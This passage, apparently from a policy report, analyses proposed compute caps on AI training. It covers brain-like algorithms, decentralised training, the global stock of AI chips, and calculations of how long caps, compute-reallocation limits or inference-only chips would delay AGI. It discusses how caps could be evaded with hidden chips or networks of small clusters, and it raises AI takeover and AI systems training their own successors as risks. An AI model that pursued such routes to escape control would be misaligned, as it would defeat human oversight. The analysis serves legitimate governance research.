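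Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. A critic of the first claim pointed out that a 286 is too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of live video. Byrnes also doubts that 16 megabytes, the most memory the chip can use, would hold enough knowledge of the world.

Chess programs are some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. By Byrnes's rough figures, a program with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat every human player, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has used this kind of comparison to suggest that a brain no better than a crow's, but designed for science, might do science better than people. He called this conceivable rather than likely. Chess has fixed rules and a board of 64 squares, so we may learn little from it about how much computation science needs.

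*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* challenges the assumption that an AI could become many orders of magnitude more efficient than a brain. A follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, describes brains as "already reasonably pareto-efficient", meaning that a design could hardly improve on them in one respect without getting worse in another. A commenter objected that the same reasoning would have ruled out the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and people. Even if both pieces are right, they count much more against Yudkowsky than against Byrnes, whose argument requires software only to match the brain.

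### Why people learn from so little data

People learn from far less language data than frontier models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in June 2026, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many and possibly a million times. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) suggests that children may need less data because they already have some concepts, connect words to what they see and hear, and learn by interacting with other people.

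*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reply to Byrnes from June 2026, argues that explanations like these leave little need for an undiscovered algorithm. It describes an experiment in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies so that players couldn't recognise them, finishing took more than 20 minutes. People learn a new game quickly partly because they already know a lot that applies to it. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent years learning how objects move.

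But prior knowledge can't explain everything, because the genome holds only 750 megabytes, far too little to store anything like a trained frontier model. Evolution could have supplied a good learning procedure and useful drives such as curiosity, but each person still has to learn most facts and skills. The sights and sounds that children take in can't be the explanation either, since people who are both blind and deaf can be just as intelligent as anyone else.

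The brain's size might also help, because larger models need less data. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 to 20 times the number of parameters in a frontier model. But the scaling law behind Epoch's Direct Approach limits how much size can do. Suppose a developer has balanced parameters and data to get the lowest loss for the compute. Even an infinitely large model could reach the same loss only by using some data, and the saving would be a factor of

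(1 + β ÷ α)^(1 ÷ β) = (1 + 0.28 ÷ 0.34)^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

The saving could be larger for a small model trained on more data than this balance calls for. Still, a factor of about ten is tiny next to 50,000. If the scaling law is even roughly right, people must learn differently than today's language models do.

A different way of learning could still take a lot of computation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that the brain uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on simulated experience. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learned Atari games this way. After only about two hours of play on each game, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it did badly on some games that need long exploration before any reward. It used extra computation to simulate possible moves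 and to learn again from its earlier games.

Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained on about 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would still count the other 39,999,900. He argues that this kind of data efficiency doesn't make a program as efficient as a person. It also may not save any computation, so it may not make training under a compute cap any easier.

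The reply to Byrnes concludes that training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer graphics card could provide. A thousand RTX 4090s running at top speed for a year would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's cap and far below Aguirre's. Byrnes answers that he bases his estimate mainly on how much computation the brain does, and only slightly on how little data it needs. The disagreement is therefore about whether programmers could match the brain's efficiency on a chip, which data from current systems can't settle.

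### What small systems have achieved

The best-known recent result comes from a model with 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports that her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) solved 45 per cent of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. TRM did better than most language models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01 per cent of their parameters. Large models have since scored much higher on both tests.

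TRM has only two layers, but it uses them repeatedly. It starts with a rough answer and working notes stored as numbers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's ARC competition, the model updates its notes several times, uses them to revise its answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM uses a single network and scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 than an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the earlier system used two networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3 per cent.

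These models' scores are weaker evidence of general intelligence because of how the models are trained. They learn from roughly a thousand puzzles, plus copies that researchers make by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. The training data includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the final answers. TRM also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines how this label and extra computation at test time affect its score. A model trained this way can't start on an unfamiliar puzzle straight away, as a person can. It also can't read, hold a conversation or write a program.

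Researchers have continued to develop TRM, most recently in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026). TRM shows that the number of parameters can be a poor guide to performance on a narrow reasoning task. But an AGI also needs broad knowledge, and nobody has shown that a network this small could hold it.

Language is a better test of breadth. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits most entrants to 100 million words of training text, about what a child has heard by the age of 12, and those in a stricter category to 10 million. In the first year, the winning design scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on vastly more text, but these tests cover far less than a modern language model can do. In the second year, the organisers found that entries trained with more computation generally did better, so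 part of the improvement came from using more computation on the same amount of text.

Some methods save both data and computation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2026 experiment in which a language model first trained on 160 million tokens of computer-generated, non-linguistic patterns. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model trained from scratch. That gain is useful but far smaller than the factor of a thousand that Byrnes's forecast requires.

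Some researchers who want to replace language models still rely on a lot of data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video. They would predict a simplified description of what happens next instead of every pixel, and would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of this type released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video. The model then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple tasks for a robot arm. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training on small, carefully filtered datasets, but its networks would be extremely large and might not fit on a small computer.

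### Knowing that an algorithm exists is not finding it

The brain proves that efficient general learning is possible, but that is almost no help in predicting when people will work out how to do it. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem, but Byrnes points out that they still have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that simulations based on those theories are only toy models. Evolution found the algorithm, but Cotra estimates that its search took about 10^41 FLOP. Engineers should need far less, partly because they can study the finished brain, but nobody knows how much less.

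A common objection is that someone would have found a far better method by now if one existed, since it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes answers that simple ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. Mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann Hypothesis, despite a $1 million prize, and the proof might turn out to be short. By the same reasoning, though, a better method could take many more decades to find.

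The history of AI gives another reason for doubt. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that across 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had proved the most effective by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs that relied on more computation eventually beat programs into which researchers had tried to build human knowledge.

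How much the bitter lesson counts against a small AGI depends on how one reads it. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" version, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods based on computation have usually beaten methods based on human knowledge. A brain-like algorithm would fit the soft version well, because it would learn nearly everything for itself. Language models arguably fit it less well, because they get much of their ability from text that people wrote. Only the hard version counts directly against Byrnes, and the Transformer is a partial exception to it, since researchers needed a better design as well as more chips.

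The history does suggest that a new method would work best on a large computer at first, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues the same in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects early versions of a brain-like algorithm to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. Developers would make up for this by using big clusters and combining the new method with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research.

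Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. He says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but that developing them to this point took years. Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that brain-like AI would develop faster because it wouldn't depend on huge training sets, and because each experiment would need so little computation that researchers could run many more. Byrnes is assuming that the algorithm is already efficient, which Greenblatt disputes.

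Greenblatt's picture is more plausible, since new methods in machine learning have usually needed a lot of refinement. If he is right, a compute cap would also constrain developers more. An AGI that took a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime to train would need 10^27 FLOP, which is exactly Aguirre's limit and a thousand times MIRI's. Under MIRI's cap, developers would have to make the new algorithm a thousand times more efficient before they could legally train an AGI with it. But the cap would also prevent the large early system that Greenblatt expects, which might have given governments some warning.

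### Why this route is so hard to forecast

Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for an algorithm that nobody has found, whereas they can estimate how quickly language models are improving and ask how long that will last. TRM's score on grid puzzles doesn't measure progress towards such an algorithm, and neither does the number of neuroscience papers. Byrnes says the new kind of AI will "probably" take 5 to 25 years to arrive, then adds, "But who knows!" Others conclude from the same gap between people and machines that AGI is a long way off, because nobody knows how to close that gap.

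Byrnes expects little warning even once researchers are close. A brain-like system would have to learn language and reasoning for itself, so he thinks it would look unimpressive next to language models until most of the hard work was done. He guesses that getting from a system clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of research. He thinks this would take two years at most, and says it might happen within a single training run.

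If Byrnes is right, AGI could come from a scattered group of researchers who test ideas in small models and publish them online. He thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate this work. He also worries that campaigns against language models could speed it up, because many of these researchers present their methods as a safer or more controllable alternative. MIRI's draft allows for extending its research restrictions to such approaches, but on Byrnes's account, tens of thousands of people might already have the hardware to train a superintelligence by the time regulators saw the need to do so.

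## How much computation could small or scattered clusters supply?

A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would take about 2,500 years to repeat the largest known training run. Many small clusters working together could do far more. By the end of 2025, one public network was fast enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, though no such network had come close to a frontier run.

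### From chips to training compute

For 16 H100s at 40 per cent of top speed, a year's work is:

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The table repeats this calculation for other hardware. University clusters vary widely, so the 200 H100s in the table are only an example. The last row is Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI ranks it as the largest AI data centre by computing power, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

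| Hardware | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's training (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card (RTX 4090) | 10^21 | 1,000 years | 500,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| University cluster of 200 H100s | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 months | 200 years |
| Data centre with 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days | 4 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1.4 × 10^28 | Under 40 minutes | 2 weeks |

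If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a developer with 16 H100s would do better to wait four years and train for one than to train for the five years needed to reach MIRI's limit. The one-year run would use a fifth of the computation, but its methods would be 81 times as efficient as those available at the start. The practical limit for 16 H100s is therefore closer to one year's computation, or about two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3.

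Which hardware matters also depends on where the limit is set. A university could exceed MIRI's limit within months, but exceeding Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s.

### Precision and memory

Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and almost twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which most frontier training runs now use, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates. At 8 bits, the 16-chip cluster could perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP a year and reach MIRI's limit in two and a half years, if its owner kept the chips equally busy.

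The speed gains from shorter number formats are nearly used up. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Moving from 8 bits to 4 could roughly double the speed again on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic.

A small cluster may also run out of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store the parameter, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could train a model with at most about 80 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer because the intermediate results of the calculation also use memory. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would fill the memory of more than 130 H100s. Developers can move some of the data to cheaper, slower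 memory, but training then takes longer.

For 16 H100s, time is usually a tighter limit than memory. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, they could train a model with about 40 billion parameters in a year, and a model of that size would fit in their memory. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could train a model with only about 1.5 billion parameters on its own.

Running a trained model takes much less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so a group with too few chips to train such a model could still run it.

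### How training over the internet works

During ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and works out how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results before starting the next batch, often several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Data centres have very fast links for this, but a typical home connection can upload only about 60 megabits a second.

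Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what happens if developers use the ordinary method over such a connection. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, exchanging one update would take about eight days:

2 × (671 × 10^9 parameters) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days

The factor of two covers sending and receiving. Training would take about 235,000 updates, or some 5,000 years of communication.

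Developers get around this mainly by having the nodes (computers or clusters in the network) communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each node holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps. The nodes then combine their changes and continue from the same updated model. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in performance. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts it by another factor of eight. In theory, these savings together would reduce the 5,000 years to just over one.

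Nodes can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round, or send part of the model while the chips keep working. In 2025, a version of DiLoCo that used this second method and sent the data as 4-bit numbers reduced the required bandwidth about a hundredfold.

These methods don't help a node that is too small to hold the model. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, instead gives each node a few of the model's layers and compresses the data that passes between nodes by up to a hundred times. As models grow, the nodes spend less of their time waiting for data, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data it sends but quadruples its computation.

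Training across scattered clusters wastes some computation. With DiLoCo, training on eight nodes instead of one harms the model as much as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 nodes, which nobody has tested, the network would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

RL suits scattered hardware better, because a node can generate attempts with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect, another company in this field, used more than 800 nodes to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. But the company used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger RL run.

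Large companies may also train one model at several sites, in their case to get enough power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites that would together draw 10 gigawatts, more than a company could easily get in one place. Each site would still be an enormous data centre, so this technique would do little to help the owner of a small cluster.

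### The largest runs and how far they could scale

According to Epoch AI, the largest public pre-training runs over the internet by December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. They were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Pluralis's Protocol Model (8 billion) and Nous Research's Consilience (40 billion). Grok 4 used roughly a thousand to ten thousand times as much compute. A single cluster of 16 H100s could match INTELLECT-1's total compute in three and a half months.

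INTELLECT-1 also shows that the loss in quality can be modest. Using test results from INTELLECT-1's developers, Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a small Qwen model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. That is only one comparison, at a scale far below the frontier.

A faster network, Templar, operated by Covenant AI, was already training a 72-billion-parameter model at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about as much as 2,250 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. At that rate it would perform 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, but 10^27 would take 35 years.

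INTELLECT-1 used only two of the methods for saving bandwidth. Its nodes exchanged data once every 100 steps and sent it as 8-bit numbers. They typically trained for 38 minutes and then communicated for seven. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger, and so a run with about 64 times as much compute. Communicating while the chips work could increase compute another fourfold. Together, these two changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP over similar connections. Developers have not tested all these methods at scale or in combination, so the actual gain may be smaller.

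Gathering enough hardware is probably harder. Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will continue, and uses two earlier networks to estimate how large decentralised runs could get.

Volunteers lent their computers to Folding@home to simulate proteins. At its peak, the project reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if every machine ran at full speed throughout. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, still eight times MIRI's limit.

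Bitcoin's network contains equipment worth roughly $30 billion. Spent on AI chips, the same money would buy a gigawatt-scale site capable of a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so they show only how much people will invest in a scattered network that pays them. A training network would need a comparable source of income to attract similar investment.

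From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as in 2025. All of that range of training compute is above MIRI's limit, but only the top exceeds Aguirre's. Epoch AI still thinks decentralised networks are unlikely to match frontier runs this decade.

A smaller network could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Five clusters of 16 H100s, with hardware costing about $2.5 million in 2025 prices, could together do so in a year. About a thousand gaming cards could too, if their owners split the model between them. Either network would produce a somewhat worse model than a single cluster could with the same computation. Any moratorium that relies on monitoring large clusters becomes weaker as the amount of hardware outside them grows.

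### Who has the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent by the same estimates, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Customs and production records suggest a higher share, with Epoch AI's *AI chips* reporting that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

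The share of AI compute in very large data centres is less certain. The 96 data centres that Epoch AI tracks held an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The rest isn't necessarily in small clusters, because Epoch AI covers the United States better than other countries and may be missing large sites elsewhere. But it acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts, each still far larger than a university cluster, could together hold a significant amount.

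Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's stock of AI chips above 15 million H100-equivalents. The stock had tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Growth in the computing power added each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

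The stock is so large that a tiny fraction of it can be enough to break a strict cap. Inspectors who located 99.99 per cent of it would still miss about 4,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips were in one place, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week. If inspectors missed 1 per cent, the missing chips could in principle perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, five times Aguirre's limit. Their owners would have to bring them together or connect them well, and the record of training over the internet suggests that this would be difficult for hundreds of thousands of chips. These totals leave out gaming cards, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from five large designers.

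*The Closing Window* predicts that governments could track new AI chips considerably more easily than chips already sold, because production depends on a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the special memory the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If a moratorium began later, governments would have many more existing chips to find.

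### How quickly chips get cheaper

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents caps a cluster's total speed, so better chips don't increase the amount of computation the limit allows. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so about seven of them would reach the limit. But better chips make a cluster at the limit cheaper, so more people can afford one.

Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At that rate, hardware equivalent to the 16 H100s that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $250,000 in early 2028 and about $30,000 in 2035. Some chips have improved faster. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 did in 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, probably in part because it could use less precise numbers.

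The amount of computation that chips provide per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, much more slowly than even the lower estimates of catch-up progress. If this long-run rate continues, $500,000 would buy enough chips to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year by about 2031. Enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training in a year would not fall to that price until the early 2050s. A moratorium that also restricted chip production or design could slow the fall in prices further.

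## How long would a compute cap hold off AGI?

If AGI needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, a cap of 10^24 would hold it off for about two to six years if training efficiency kept improving at the rates researchers have measured. If a moratorium slowed those gains to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would hold AGI off for about 17 years. A cap at the size of today's largest runs might hold it off for only a few months. Published judgments of how long particular proposals would hold off AGI range from a few months to several decades, mainly because the proposals allow very different amounts of research.

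### The calculation

The time depends on the compute that AGI would need with today's methods, the size of the cap, and the factor by which methods improve each year:

years = ln(AGI compute ÷ cap) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

For example, suppose training AGI would take 10^27 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of that. If the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, it would reach the cap after about 6.3 years, and a developer could then train AGI legally.

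The table uses three possible compute requirements for AGI. The lowest, 10^27 FLOP, is about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and the middle one, 10^29, is about 200 times Grok 4's. The highest, 5 × 10^30, follows from Davidson's central guess if Grok 4 could readily do a fifth of cognitive work. The gains of 3, 6 and 20 times a year come from the studies of catch-up progress, and the gain of 1.5 times a year represents a moratorium that slows research considerably.

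| AGI needs | Cap | 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 (MIRI) | 17 years | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10^24 (MIRI) | 28 years | 10.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 10^24 (MIRI) | 38 years | 14 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1.7 years | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 13 years | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
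| 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 23 years | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

Grok 4's training run may no longer be the largest. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At 40 per cent of top speed, 100,000 chips as fast as H100s would do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months. If OpenAI's chips were faster, the run used more compute, and a cap set at that level could allow a run of 10^27 FLOP immediately.

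*AI breakout time* describes another weakness of a high cap. Each new model helps researchers build the next one, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. The closer developers are to such a system when a pause begins, the less time someone who breaks the rules will need to finish building it.

The yearly efficiency gain affects the delay more than the exact cap does. If efficiency triples each year, making the cap ten times stricter adds only 2.1 years. At that rate, if AGI currently requires 10^27 FLOP, governments relying on a cap alone would have to set it at about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to delay AGI by 17 years. One gaming card could perform that much computation in around three days. Slowing the gains to 1.5 times a year would produce the same delay with the cap still at 10^24 FLOP.

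The delay from a cap is shorter than the times in the table, because AGI would also take time to arrive without one. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which would close the gap between Grok 4 and a requirement of 10^29 in about two years. Reaching that requirement under MIRI's cap would take 10.5 years, so the cap would add 8.5 years.

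A cap would add less delay if growth in compute were going to slow anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and putting it to use. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and that stock of hardware was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push that back to about 2035. If training runs grew only 2.2-fold a year, an uncapped developer would need 2.8 years to reach 10^29 FLOP, and MIRI's cap would add slightly under eight years.

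### Would efficiency keep improving at the same rate?

The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, but catching up with existing models is probably easier than going beyond them, so it may be more realistic to split the time into two stages. Under MIRI's cap, developers would first have to match Grok 4 with a five-hundredth of its compute. That would take 2.7 years if the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. If AGI needs 10^29 FLOP, they would then have to cut the compute needed another 200-fold, with no stronger model to learn from. That would take 4.8 years if it fell 3-fold a year, or 13 years if it fell 1.5-fold, for a total of about 8 to 16 years. The first stage could be much shorter, because DeepSeek had already come close to Grok 4's test scores with less than a hundredth of its compute.

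Past gains also depended on growing numbers of researchers and chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models this with a standard assumption from the economics of growth:

growth rate of efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty

Efficiency gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and that effort stops growing when a ban begins. Efficiency would then improve about 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. After ten years it would have improved only 12-fold in total, and a thousandfold gain would take about 900 years. If efficiency has instead been improving tenfold a year with the same growth in effort, a thousandfold gain would take about 24 years, compared with three years under the simple formula.

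A cap on the size of each training run wouldn't stop research effort from growing, since companies could still hire people, buy chips for small experiments and use AI agents. So the 900-year figure isn't a forecast for most proposals, but it shows why freezing all the inputs to research could hold off AGI far longer than capping training runs.

The same model probably understates how much a cut in compute would slow developers. It assumes that they can always build on earlier training, but some new capabilities may require training a different design from scratch, which takes longer with less compute.

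A sudden discovery could shorten the time a lot, especially if steady progress were slow. The Transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Another discovery as important would bring AGI forward by 1.8 years if steady progress were cutting the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, and by almost five years if the factor were 1.5. A moratorium that slowed ordinary research would therefore depend more on nobody making such a discovery.

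The formula also assumes that developers must train AGI from scratch under the cap. If the law let them add large amounts of reinforcement learning to a pre-ban model, they would start with the compute already spent on that model, and the table would overstate how long the cap could hold off AGI.

### Slower growth in compute

Forecasts of AI progress under slower compute growth avoid some of these problems, because they don't require an estimate of how much compute AGI needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that a model can complete with a given reliability. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. If the two rates stayed proportional down to zero, time horizon would stop growing when compute did.

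They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. From this they estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. The test supports the idea that the length of tasks models can complete grows predictably with compute, but it can't show whether researchers would stop finding better algorithms if compute stopped growing.

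*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a very different central estimate, that a freeze on training compute would slow progress by a little under half. Historical data can't easily settle the disagreement because compute, research staff and algorithms all grew together for years, so nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve when compute is held fixed.

A milder policy would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes this. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which independent auditors would check. The limit would cover training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of AI to help with these. It would also cover safety research that made models more capable.

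Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15 per cent limit would cut that compute slightly more than fourfold. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. A company that grew at the same rate would regain its original capabilities compute in about a year and a half without exceeding the limit.

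A cap set as a share of a company's compute can't hold off AGI for as long as one set at a fixed number of FLOP, because the permitted amount rises with every chip the company buys. The delay would stay at a year or two instead of growing over time. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable, either MIRI's agreement or their own group's Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree to avoid a race.

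Stricter limits on how companies divide their compute would hold off AGI for longer. Three months earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and another 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. By the same arithmetic, a company that had been spending 64 per cent on capabilities would need 2.7 years of compute growth to return to its old level of capabilities compute. They also suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only after it is perhaps nine months old, compared with Anthropic's 14 days.

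*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also argues for limiting total research compute rather than pausing training runs for six months. The table supports this, because research compute affects how fast efficiency improves, and a short pause in large runs barely changes that rate.

These policies could begin in one country, so their effect depends on how quickly others catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. American companies would also lose proportionally less ground than compute, since each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would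 shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

That is more optimistic than Scher and colleagues, who thought an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The estimates aren't quite comparable, because ChinaTalk's is for a slowdown and theirs is for a halt. Under either policy, a country acting alone could delay its own AGI for much longer than it could delay AGI worldwide.

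### A decade on inference-only chips

The longest numerical estimate of the delay comes from a proposal to change the chips themselves. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on this "hardwired pause" in October 2026. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

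Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but can't practically train new ones. Some could have a model's design and parameters built permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because they go out of date when the next model appears. During a pause, they would stay useful for years.

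Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived, and inspectors would monitor the old chips until they were retired. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and another co-author, told Nautilus that inference-only chips would also prevent an AI system from training its own successor. A model could still suggest better algorithms, but it could test them only on the remaining training chips. Scientists could use some of those chips in internationally run "preserves" for research they declared and carried out openly.

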